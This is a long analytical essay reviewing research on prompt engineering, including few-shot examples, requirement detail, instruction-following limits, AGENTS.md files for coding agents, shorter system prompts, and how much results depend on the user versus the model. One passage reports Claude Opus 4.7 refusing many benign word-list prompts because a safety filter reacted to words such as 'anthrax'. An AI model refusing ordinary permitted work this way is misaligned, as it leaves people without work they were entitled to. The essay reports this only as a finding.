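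Worked examples also help less than they used to. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that traditional ones were largely ineffective for open models of the time, such as Qwen2.5. It suggests that the reasoning in these examples may be less sophisticated than what the models produce on their own. For instance, a model that can solve competition math problems gains little from an example of simple addition.

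The results for programming are less clear. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared older and newer models from three developers on 195 Python tasks, running each prompt three times. On average, two examples helped GPT-3.5 solve 8 more tasks, but GPT-4o only 2 more. With Alibaba's models, the newer version benefited more. Given examples, Qwen2 solved 4 fewer tasks, while Qwen2.5 solved about 2 more.

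Rudyk and colleagues conclude that how a prompt technique's effect changes between older and newer models depends on the model family. That may well be true, but shifts of a few tasks in 195 are weak evidence for it, and all of the models date from 2024 or earlier. A longer prompt, with two correct worked examples and two wrong explanations, kept its benefit better than other techniques. It helped GPT-4o solve nearly 8 more tasks than the plain request did, a slightly larger gain than with GPT-3.5. A plain step-by-step instruction slightly reduced the number of tasks each model solved.

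The best recent evidence in favour of examples comes from tasks with no single right answer. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, asked eight models to rate how polite emails were and how offensive Reddit comments were. They compared the models' average ratings with those of different groups of people, such as people over 50. These are the average errors for five of the models, in points, with and without a few rated examples in the prompt:

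| Model | Offensiveness: no examples | Offensiveness: examples | Politeness: no examples | Politeness: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.9 | 5.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.7 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7 | 13.5 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 8.2 | 9.1 |

Mehrotra and colleagues report that prompts with examples were best or tied for best on seven of the eight models in each task. For politeness, this depends on their other measure, how often a model's range of estimates contained a group's true average. By average error, examples made three of these five models slightly worse at judging politeness. They also made Claude Opus 4.6 clearly worse at judging offensiveness.

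Still, some of the improvements were very large, and these came where the model had been furthest from the human ratings. The people in this sample rarely found comments very offensive. On a scale from 1 to 5, men's ratings averaged 1.77 and women's 1.58. A model can't work out by reasoning alone how harshly a particular group will judge a comment, but a few of the group's ratings give it a fair idea.

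This is probably why examples have remained more useful here than in mathematics. Developers can train a model to reason by default because reasoning helps everyone with hard problems, but people disagree about what is offensive, so no single trained-in standard would suit them all. The office manager's firm may also have its own view of which contract clauses deserve a warning. If so, a reasoning model might need to see two or three clauses the firm has flagged before, though it doesn't need her to explain how to read a contract.

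## Does a more detailed specification produce better work?

The office manager could write down what the firm wants from a summary instead of showing the model clauses the firm has flagged before. She could ask for every deadline, any limit on price rises, a warning about automatic renewal and a dozen other things. Each line rules out some summaries she wouldn't like, but it also gives the model one more requirement to keep track of, and some lines will be wrong for some contracts.

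### What people leave out

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured what happens to requirements a prompt omits. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. A travel adviser, for example, should mention visa rules and warn about weather that might spoil an activity. Some requirements came from existing prompts. GPT-4o suggested the others, and the researchers kept those that at least one of three people thought important.

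Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in some prompts and not in others. Software or a judge model then checked the replies against all 20. In a sample, the judge model's verdicts matched human verdicts 95.6% of the time.

Leaving out a requirement lowered the share of replies that met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points across GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini and an open Llama model, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. This is good evidence that detail can help. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

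The models were better at guessing requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, than conditional requirements, which matter only for some requests. They reached the 98% standard in 70.7% of cases for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones. The second figure is probably too high, because the judge counted a conditional requirement as met whenever it didn't apply.

People who write prompts don't seem to choose their details with this in mind. The models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts without being told to. Only 14.3% of those requirements were conditional, compared with 40% of the full list. So the prompts mostly specified what the models would have done anyway and left out much of what they were bad at guessing. By this reasoning, the office manager would do better to replace the line asking for clear headings with one asking the model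 to point out any exhibit the agreement mentions but she hasn't attached.

One reason to state even the requirements that a model usually guesses is that it meets them less consistently when they are unstated. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements were in the prompt, success varied more than twice as much on unstated requirements as on stated ones. Unstated requirements were also more likely to go unmet after a developer updated the model.

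Stating every requirement in a prompt can make a model less likely to meet each one. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it contained 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 79.7%. Some requirements clashed, such as making a product description easy to skim while using no formatting. But GPT-4o also nearly stopped using analogies and examples to explain code, a fall of 81.3 percentage points, where Yang and colleagues saw no obvious conflict. They attributed such cases to the models' limited ability to follow instructions. This one may have a simpler cause, since the same list limited the explanation to 500 words and analogies are easy to cut.

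Stating every requirement still seems better than stating none. Crowding the prompt with requirements led to a drop of 14 to 19 points, while omitting them led to a drop of 22.6. The comparison is rough because the omission figure comes from prompts with 10 requirements and a different mix of models.

Stating only what the model won't do by default may work better still. Yang and colleagues had a program search for the best subset of requirements to give Llama. The prompts shrank by more than 40%, and the average score rose by 3.8 points. Most of that rise came from product descriptions, where the score went from 83.5% to 92.2%. On the other two tasks the score rose by less than 2 points, which could easily be noise, but the shorter prompts still did at least as well.

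### How many instructions can a model follow?

In July 2025, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues introduced a test called IFScale in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* Models had to write a business report that contained up to 500 specified words, such as "customer" and "revenue". When the list had all 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Models tended to follow earlier instructions more often than later ones.

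These results were soon out of date. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in spring 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models did about as badly as before, which suggests that the two tests are comparable. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000, while GPT-5.5 still included about 99% at 5,000.

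Some failures at these lengths had little to do with models losing track of the instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused many prompts, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". GPT-5.5 sometimes started a report and then explained that a coherent one couldn't contain 4,000 required terms.

From this, Arize concluded that prompts can now be extremely detailed. But including a word is an unusually easy instruction. The model can do it at any point in the report, and having done it, can forget about it. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used harder ones, such as avoiding a letter throughout, writing an exact number of paragraphs, or making each sentence longer than the last. Each prompt combined between 1 and 12 of these, and software checked every one. These are the results for five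 of the 15 models:

| Model | Instructions followed (%) | Replies that followed every instruction (%) | Number of instructions at which fewer than half of replies followed them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8 | 64.2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0 | 49.6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6 | 31.6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 17.3 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4 | 12.4 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 could handle 5,000 instructions on one test but struggled with seven on the other, partly because the tests used different kinds of instructions and partly because they were scored differently. In Vasileva's data, each added instruction cut the success rate by twice as large a share for instructions about structure as for instructions about words. Arize counted the share of instructions followed, whereas the last two columns of the table require all of them to be followed. A report that includes 99% of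 5,000 required words is missing about 50, so it would fail Vasileva's standard.

The stricter standard gets demanding very fast, as it did when a model had to answer every rephrasing of a question correctly. If a model follows each of k instructions with probability p, and its failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability

p^k

Vasileva found that failures were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.07 between pairs of instructions. Averaged over all the models, p also fell by about 8% of its value with each added instruction, from 72% for one instruction to about 41% for eight.

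By the same formula, if GPT-4o meets 85% of 19 requirements on average, only about one reply in twenty meets them all. Whether that matters depends on the job. A travel itinerary that meets 16 of 19 requirements is probably fine, but a file that breaks one formatting rule may not open.

Vasileva also tried to improve the models' performance. Asking for a plan first made no difference. Letting a model correct its own reply, or taking the best of five replies, delayed the fall below 50% by only one or two instructions. The order of the instructions barely mattered, unlike in the 2025 test.

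A contract specification can have more than seven requirements, since few people need anything like an essay without the letter "e". Most of the office manager's requirements resemble those Yang and colleagues tested, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, mostly met those even when there were 19. Adding an instruction that applies to the whole answer, such as a word limit, calls for more caution than asking the model to mention one more clause.

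### Standing instructions for coding agents

Programmers also have to decide how much detail to give a coding agent, which is a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit a program. Many teams write standing instructions for such agents in a file called AGENTS.md, which the software adds to the context at the start of each task. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file, which typically describes how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow.

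*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help on 138 real bug fixes and feature additions from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file. Four agents attempted each task without the file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated itself. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from well-known projects, with and without a generated file. A task counted as solved if the program then passed a set of tests.

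The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average (p = 0.21), while generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on the well-known projects and 2 points on the others. All three differences could be chance. Generated files clearly raised the cost, by 20% and 23% respectively, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The files did change how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for installing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more files, and GPT-5.2's reasoning was about 20% longer. The extra work cost money, but the agents didn't solve noticeably more tasks. Descriptions of how the project was organised didn't help agents find the relevant files any sooner, presumably because an agent can look through the folders itself.

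Two features of the study's design probably made it hard to detect a benefit from the files. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite every task into a precise description of the expected behaviour, so the agents already had a detailed specification. The tests also checked only whether the program worked. A team that writes "use uv" mostly wants its project to stay consistent, and agents got no credit for following such an instruction. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that general background makes an agent more competent, but much less evidence about whether teams get code they are happier with.

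In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts without the context file and 55.6% with it. Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded in 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed a gain of several percentage points.

Its more useful part examines attempts that failed only a few tests. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill in these cases, not facts about the project. In one, the program needed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure instead. In another, the agent knew the rule it had to enforce but connected the check incorrectly.

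The second example does look like a lapse of skill. The first is less clear, because one more sentence in the request might have fixed it. The agents were working from a description the original programmer wrote for colleagues, which may well have left out the choice between renewing and retrying. A general file about the project could hardly have covered that choice, but a better specification of this task could have.

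One line in one file did seem to change how an agent worked. The file, for a project called opshin, warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt on average and took about 45 minutes. With the warning always in its context, it ran the full suite 2.44 times and took about 34 minutes. The difference could be chance, since it comes from only a handful of tasks, and Codex showed no such change. But the effect is plausible, because without the warning an agent can find out how slow the tests are only by running them.

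It might also explain a disagreement about cost. Khatri cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues that found AGENTS.md files reduced agents' running time and the number of tokens they wrote. Instructions to avoid slow work should save money, and instructions to test everything should add to the cost, so the files could raise or lower costs on average.

### The 80% that Anthropic removed

Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's long system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and found "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. Staff member Thariq Shihipar reported this in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, published on July 24, 2026.

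One of the rules it replaced told the model to write no code comments by default and never more than one short line. Anthropic had included the rule because older models often wrote comments that were wrong. But it didn't suit very complicated code, which may need a paragraph of explanation, or users who like more documentation. The new prompt instructs the model to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

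The old rule gives the wrong result for a team that begins every function with a paragraph explaining what it does. The new rule gives the right result for that team, and also for a team that writes no comments at all. It is shorter than the old rule but not really vaguer, because it ties the answer to something the model can look up.

Shihipar's colleague Cat Wu described the general problem in an interview published by the programmer Simon Willison, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). When the team reviewed the old prompt, it found statements that were true about 90% of the time, but a system prompt applies to every request, including the other 10%. Her example was an instruction to always check interface changes by running the program, which is excessive when the user has asked for a quick change to one piece of text.

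Some simple arithmetic shows when such a rule is worth having. Let a be the share of requests for which the rule is right, and m the share for which the model would decide correctly on its own. A model that always obeys the rule is right a of the time, so the rule helps only if

a > m

The same rule can help an older model and hurt a newer one on the same requests. Suppose a rule is right 90% of the time. If an older model would decide correctly in 70% of cases without it, following the rule cuts its mistakes from 30 in a hundred to 10. If a newer model would decide correctly in 97% of cases, following the rule raises its mistakes from 3 in a hundred to 10. (The 70% and 97% are invented.) This fits with what Wu told Willison, that Anthropic still gives its older models the full prompt.

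Models don't always follow every instruction. When Anthropic staff read records of their own use of Claude, they found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", from different parts of the context. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it needed more reasoning. A bad rule may therefore require extra computation more often than it causes a mistake.

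Anthropic moved some of the 80% rather than deleting it. It deleted examples of how to use tools, which it had come to think were narrowing what the model tried. It also deleted duplicate instructions, keeping the copy in the tool's own description. But it moved the instructions for reviewing and verifying code into separate files, which the model opens when it needs them, so a model that is reviewing code may still read quite a lot about how to do it.

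### How good is the evidence for shorter prompts?

Anthropic hasn't published which evaluations it used to get this result, how many tasks they contained or what the scores were, so nobody outside the company can work out how large a loss they could have detected. Suppose each version of the prompt was tried on 500 tasks, with a true success rate of 80% and independent errors. The difference between the two scores would have a standard error of 2.5 points, so a real loss of 3 points would often look like noise. Using the same tasks for both versions would reduce the problem but not remove it.

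Anthropic had missed a loss of about this size three months earlier. On April 16, 2026, it added a line to the same system prompt to make Claude Code less wordy. According to InfoQ (2026), the line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained of worse results from several changes made around that time, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in quality for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20. By Anthropic's account, the line lowered quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

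This episode shows that one careless instruction can make a strong model worse, which supports cutting unnecessary instructions. But it also shows that Anthropic's tests could pass a prompt that was harming the product. Asked whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt change improved things, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence". The team started by testing whether Claude fixes a bug, and is still adding tests for habits that annoy users, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. A deleted instruction might have been preventing a problem that no test covers yet.

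If the scores stayed the same, the deleted text was unnecessary for those tasks, but removing it did not necessarily improve the work, since the text may have done no harm beyond using extra tokens.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding-agent tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15%, used 41–66% fewer tokens and cut costs by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges "directional" and tells developers to run their own tests.

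That caution is sensible because OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks or describe the prompts it shortened, and a bloated prompt is easier to improve than a tidy one. The leaner versions also differed in several ways at once, so the gain may come from clearer tool descriptions as much as from fewer instructions. Both companies tested coding, where an agent can read the existing program and run tests to find out what is wanted. A model that summarises contracts has fewer ways to find out what is wanted, so cutting its instructions could do more harm.

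Still, two competing developers now give similar advice that goes against their own earlier practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that older prompts often set out each step because earlier models needed help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, such prompts can narrow the model's range of solutions or make its answers mechanical. OpenAI recommends describing the outcome instead. A customer-service prompt, for example, might ask the agent to resolve the problem from start to finish, and define success as a decision based on the company's policy and the customer's account, with any permitted action completed before the reply. It wouldn't tell the agent to inspect one record, then another, then compare every field.

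An outcome-first prompt can still be long. OpenAI's version includes constraints, the evidence required, the form of the answer, and what to do if something is missing. OpenAI reserves words like "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions, such as safety limits and required fields. For decisions that depend on circumstances, such as whether to search again, it recommends explaining how to decide.

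OpenAI's advice isn't entirely uniform. Its more general guide, *Prompt engineering*, still says that GPT models benefit from more explicit instructions about how to do a task, and the same page recommends GPT-5.5 as a default. Developers who have read both guides will have to test how much instruction works best.

### What only the user knows

Three weeks before he announced the shorter system prompt, Shihipar seemed to argue the opposite in Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026). He wrote that Fable was the first model where he found the quality of the work "bottlenecked by my ability to clarify its unknowns". By unknowns he meant the differences between what he had told the model and what the job involved. Whenever the model meets one, it has to guess what he would want.

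He sorts what a user knows into four kinds, which the contract summary can illustrate:

- Known knowns are what the office manager puts in the prompt, such as a request for every deadline.
- Known unknowns are questions she knows she hasn't settled, such as whether the summary should cover expired amendments.
- Unknown knowns are too obvious for her to write down, though she would notice if they were missing. Perhaps her director reads only the first paragraph.
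- Unknown unknowns are things she has never considered, such as the possibility that a note in an exhibit conflicts with the cap on rate rises.

A longer prompt helps with the first kind and, if she stops to make some decisions, the second. It can't do much about the others, because she can't write down what hasn't occurred to her. Shihipar's suggestions are mostly ways to find these things out before the work starts. He asks Claude to interview him one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the design. He asks for several rough versions, because he can often recognise what he wants without being able to describe it. He also points to code that already behaves the right way.

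When he used Claude to edit a launch video, the picture looked dull, and he knew this had something to do with colour grading. He first planned to have Claude make several versions and pick one. Then he realised that he didn't know what good colour grading looked like, so he asked Claude to teach him. Without that knowledge, he couldn't have written the right instruction at the start.

This is one employee's account of his own company's product, with no comparison against other ways of working, and its conclusion goes further than its examples. Shihipar writes that when a long task comes back wrong, the user probably needs to spend more time on unknowns or on a plan that allows for them. That is close to claim (b), the idea that only the specification affects how well a model works. It is hard to disprove, since almost any mistake looks avoidable once someone knows what to warn against. But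 the agent in Khatri's study that had the rule right and connected the check wrongly did not fail because the request was unclear. Fable is a stronger model than the ones Khatri tested and may make fewer such mistakes, but the field guide doesn't include a count of them.

The two pieces of advice are compatible because they concern different kinds of detail. Anthropic cut instructions on how to do things the model could now work out for itself. The unknowns are facts about the job and decisions that belong to the user. In the July 24 article, Anthropic recommends keeping a project's standing instructions short and using most of them for "gotchas", facts the model wouldn't expect from looking at the files. OpenAI similarly advises that GPT-5.6 often doesn't need every step, but that developers should still supply knowledge of the field, firm limits, criteria for success and the points at which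 the model needs approval.

Even a more capable model needs to be told what it may do without approval. Only the office manager, for example, can say whether it may email the supplier. According to the technology site KOCPC, OpenAI's guide for GPT-6 Astra warns that the model stops to ask about missing information more often than GPT-5.6 did, and suggests writing out which decisions the model may make alone.

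An instruction about method can also express a preference. "Use uv" is about method, but agents almost never used uv unless a file mentioned it, because they had no other way to know the team preferred it. Similarly, an auditor may need the model to check clauses in a fixed order so that someone else can repeat the check. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the model could have worked out the instruction from the rest of the context, and would usually get it right, than whether the instruction is about method or preference.

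For the contract, that suggests leaving out advice to read carefully, go section by section and think about each clause. It suggests keeping the firm's requirement to approve renewals 90 days ahead, the director's habit of reading one paragraph, and the request to flag any missing exhibit. If she is unsure about a line, she can remove it, run the request several times on a few contracts she knows well, and see whether anything she cares about gets worse.

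## How much of the difference comes from the user and how much from the model?

Two people who give the same model the same job may get quite different results if some of the information the job requires is only in the user's head. An office manager might get a better contract summary than a friend at another firm because she writes better prompts, because she knows more about contracts, or because her firm pays for a better model. To separate the user's effect from the model's, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other the same.

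### Old prompts on a new model

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) studied this question with image models in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023, they showed each of 1,893 people a picture and asked for at least ten prompts that would reproduce it. They randomly assigned each person one of three OpenAI systems: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with its usual automatic rewriting, in which GPT-4 expands the prompt before the image model receives it. Participants didn't know which system they had. Software scored how closely each image matched the target, with 1 as a perfect match, and averaged the score over ten images per prompt to reduce the effect of chance.

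People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL-E 2, and their prompts were 24% longer. To find out how much the prompts had contributed, the researchers later ran both groups' prompts on both models. These are the average scores, measured from the score of DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2:

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
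| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on DALL-E 3 raised the score by 0.0084, which is 51% of the gain. Replacing them with prompts written for DALL-E 3 accounted for the other 49%.

This is good evidence that people adapt to a better model and that adapting improves their results. But the even split depends on the order of the steps. If you change the prompts first and the model second, the prompts contribute only 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, and the model contributes 88%. Both calculations are correct. More than a third of the gain appeared only when the new prompts ran on the new model, so that part can't be credited to either change alone.

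The prompts' share is also imprecise, because it comes from comparing different groups of people. The reported p-value of 0.024 implies a margin of error from almost none of the gain to most of it. With two other ways of scoring the images, the prompts' share was 45% and 56%.

The 49% figure describes how the average user responded to one upgrade, not how much of the difference between people comes from prompting. Individual results varied much more than the total gain from the upgrade, which was only 0.19 standard deviations. If scores are roughly normal, a random attempt with DALL-E 3 would beat a random attempt at the same picture with DALL-E 2 only about 55% of the time. Someone who described pictures well could easily do better with DALL-E 2 than most people did with DALL-E 3.

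Automatic rewriting erased 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, and it could not check the details because it never received the target picture. In the group without automatic rewriting, the researchers had to ask GPT-4 to leave the prompts alone, and it still changed 59% of them, though usually by less. The measured advantage of DALL-E 3 is therefore probably an underestimate.

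The published version of the paper, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), adds an experiment in which 1,857 people used the same systems to design logos, such as one for a brewery with a pine tree, hops and barley. A language model compared the logos in pairs. This time the model used to design the logos accounted for 93% of the gain and the prompts for 7%, a share that could be due to chance. Automatic prompt rewriting made no significant difference.

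These shares exaggerate how much the role of prompts differed between the two tasks. In standard deviations, prompts contributed about 0.09 in the picture task and 0.04 in the logo task, while the model's contribution rose from about 0.10 to 0.53. The prompts' share was smaller in the logo task mostly because the model upgrade helped much more there.

Jahani and colleagues attribute the contrast to the goal, since the first task had a fixed target and the second was open-ended. It may matter just as much that the target picture was only on the participant's screen, so every useful detail had to go through the prompt, whereas the logo brief was already in words that anyone could copy. If that is right, prompts should matter most when the user has information the model lacks. However, both experiments used the same two image models, the newer from 2023, so neither percentage is much evidence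 about a language model in late 2026.

### When is more effort worthwhile?

Jahani and colleagues also propose a formula for how the user and the model combine. Quality Q depends on the model's capacity θ, the user's skill s and the effort x that she puts into her prompts:

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Quality rises with effort but never reaches 1, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. If a unit of effort costs k, a sensible user chooses x to make Q − kx as large as possible. She stops when one more unit would add exactly as much quality as it costs, which happens when θs × e^(−θsx) = k. Solving for x gives her best effort and the resulting quality:

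x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

For a user with skill 0.5 and a cost of 0.1 per unit of effort, three models would give these results:

| Model capacity θ | Best effort | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.80 |

The upgrade from 0.3 to 0.5 raises quality by 0.27. If she kept her effort at 2.7, quality would rise only to 0.49, so the model accounts for 0.16 of the gain and her extra effort for 0.11.

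After the upgrade from 0.5 to 1.0, quality would reach 0.84 if she kept her effort at 3.7. But she is better off cutting her effort to 3.2 and accepting a quality of 0.80, because the effort she saves is worth slightly more to her than the quality she gives up. The model contributes 0.24 to the change in quality, and the change in her prompting contributes −0.04.

Best effort therefore rises with capacity only while θs/k is below e, or about 2.72. In this example, it peaks at a capacity of about 0.54. The 2025 version of the paper omits this condition and presents rising effort as a general result. Yet the appendix gives the prompting effect as

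k/(θ²s) × (1 − ln(θs/k))

which turns negative at exactly that point. In the published version, Jahani and colleagues write only that effort "may change".

The condition matters because they also assume that effort is a very small burden, which makes θs/k large. The formula then predicts that people will put less effort into their prompts after an upgrade, but the participants wrote longer ones. Length is only a rough measure of effort, so the longer prompts neither refute nor support the formula.

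The appendix also argues that skilled users gain more from adapting their prompts when prompting is easy enough. The proof requires ln(θs/k) to be greater than 2, but the prompting effect is already negative at that point, so skilled users would lose less quality than others by cutting back on effort. The formula is useful for defining the two contributions, but less so for predicting what people will do.

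It makes one prediction that fits the experiments. Because quality depends only on the product of skill and capacity, doubling the model's capacity halves the gap between two users. With a capacity of 0.5, users with skills of 0.4 and 0.8 reach a quality of 0.50 and 0.75. With a capacity of 1, they reach 0.75 and 0.88. In both image experiments, the upgrade improved the worst results most.

### Are some people better at working with a model?

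For text, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone, then others in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

Working alone, people got 55.5% of questions right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16. Llama scored 32 points lower than GPT-4o on its own, but it raised people's accuracy by only about 8 points less, and even that difference could be due to chance. In this experiment, people made up for much of the weaker model's disadvantage.

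People working with the model weren't just copying its answers, because they also improved on questions it couldn't answer alone. Riedl and Weidmann compared this with an earlier experiment in which people received an AI's advice and explanation but couldn't reply. In that experiment, people with advice did worse than people without it on every question where the AI was wrong. Conversation gives people a chance to question a bad answer, but it may not explain the whole difference between the experiments, because the tasks were also different.

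The researchers also estimated each person's ability when working alone and when working with a model. In the group with the most data, the correlation between the two was 0.64, so people who do well alone tend to do well with a model, but there are plenty of exceptions. People with less ability alone gained most from the model, which narrowed the gap between strong and weak solvers by about 59%.

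Riedl and Weidmann scored each person's prompts for signs that the person was thinking about what the model knows. People with higher scores did better with a model but no better alone. When someone's prompts showed more of this thinking than usual, the model's replies were also better. The office manager would show it by writing, "The rate card is in a separate file that you haven't seen."

The link may have another cause, because participants weren't randomly assigned to think this way. People who consider what the model knows probably also give it more information, and that information could be what helps. Both models are from 2024, and a newer model may be better at asking for missing information. Still, this is some of the best evidence that working with a model is partly a separate skill.

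### What everyday conversations can show

Anthropic has far more data from ordinary use, but that data is harder to interpret because users choose their own tasks. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic has Claude classify large samples of anonymised conversations.

In November 2025, Claude estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt and each reply. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found that the average estimates for prompts and replies had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. They took this to suggest that "how humans prompt the AI determines how effective it can be".

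That conclusion doesn't follow, because the topic affects both numbers. In the same data, prompts and replies about software development each needed 13.8 years of schooling on average, while prompts about managing everyday life needed 9.1 years and replies 9.4. Suppose 80% of conversations in one country are about software and the rest are about everyday life, and another country has the opposite mix. Prompts and replies would both average 12.9 years in the first country, while in the second prompts would average 10.0 and replies 10.3. Both averages are higher in the first country even though its people prompt no better than people in the second on the same task.

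A reply that matches the prompt's complexity isn't necessarily a good one either. If the office manager pastes in a dense clause and asks what it means, the best reply may be one a 12-year-old could read. As Appel and colleagues acknowledge, a developer could instruct a different model to use simple language with everyone. The correlation would largely disappear, but that would not show whether the answers had got worse.

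The report's success rates don't show a clear benefit from sophisticated prompts. Countries whose prompts took more schooling to understand had lower success rates. US states showed the opposite pattern, but it disappeared after the researchers controlled for income, type of use and other factors. Claude rated its own work as successful on 66% of college-level tasks and 70% of tasks below high-school level. Educated people may bring harder tasks, so these figures don't show that sophisticated prompts do harm.

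The next report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), handles this problem better. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations were successful about 5 percentage points more often. The difference fell to about 3 points in comparisons within narrow types of task, such as corporate financial analysis. It was about 4 points after the report also accounted for the model, the country and the type of use.

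This could mean that people learn to prompt through practice, but it could also reflect who signed up early and who stayed. Suppose half of all new users succeed 60% of the time and the other half 70%, for an average of 65%. If everyone in the first half gives up within six months, the remaining users will succeed 70% of the time, a 5-point advantage without anyone having learned anything. Real users don't drop out so neatly, but Anthropic itself lists this kind of dropout as a problem. Following the same people from their first week would be a better test. Claude also judged whether these conversations succeeded, and may have misjudged some of them.

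*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviours that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use. People built on or refined earlier answers in 85.7% of conversations, specified a format in 30% and checked important facts in 8.7%. Conversations with refinement averaged 2.67 of the other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest.

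Anthropic concludes that people should continue the conversation after the first answer. This may be sensible, but the data can't confirm it because the index doesn't measure the quality of the results. Part of the pattern may also arise because longer conversations give every kind of behaviour more chances to occur.

When Claude produced something such as a document or a program, people specified a format in 42.8% of conversations, compared with 28.3% of other conversations, but they checked facts in only 5.5%, compared with 9.2%. This may mean they took less care with the result, though some may have tested the program or checked the document elsewhere.

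### Can people learn to prompt better?

Randomised experiments avoid the problem that people who choose to learn prompting may differ from those who don't. In an early experiment, in 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants GPT-4 and gave some of them an overview of prompt engineering as well. According to Harvard, GPT-4 made consultants about 25% faster on a product-innovation exercise, and graders rated their work about 32% higher.

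The researchers also chose a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Consultants answered it correctly 84.5% of the time without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 and the prompting overview. The overview may have made people more willing to trust the model, though these figures alone can't show why they did worse. A current model might well solve this case, but prompting lessons could still do harm on tasks it gets wrong if they teach people to use the model without teaching them when to doubt it.

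In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) tested a 45-minute lesson on 55 engineering students. The students had to work out a rule from examples of inputs and outputs, then prompt a model to program it. The lesson taught them to describe the input, the output and how one becomes the other, and to give an example. A control group spent the same time learning to read code.

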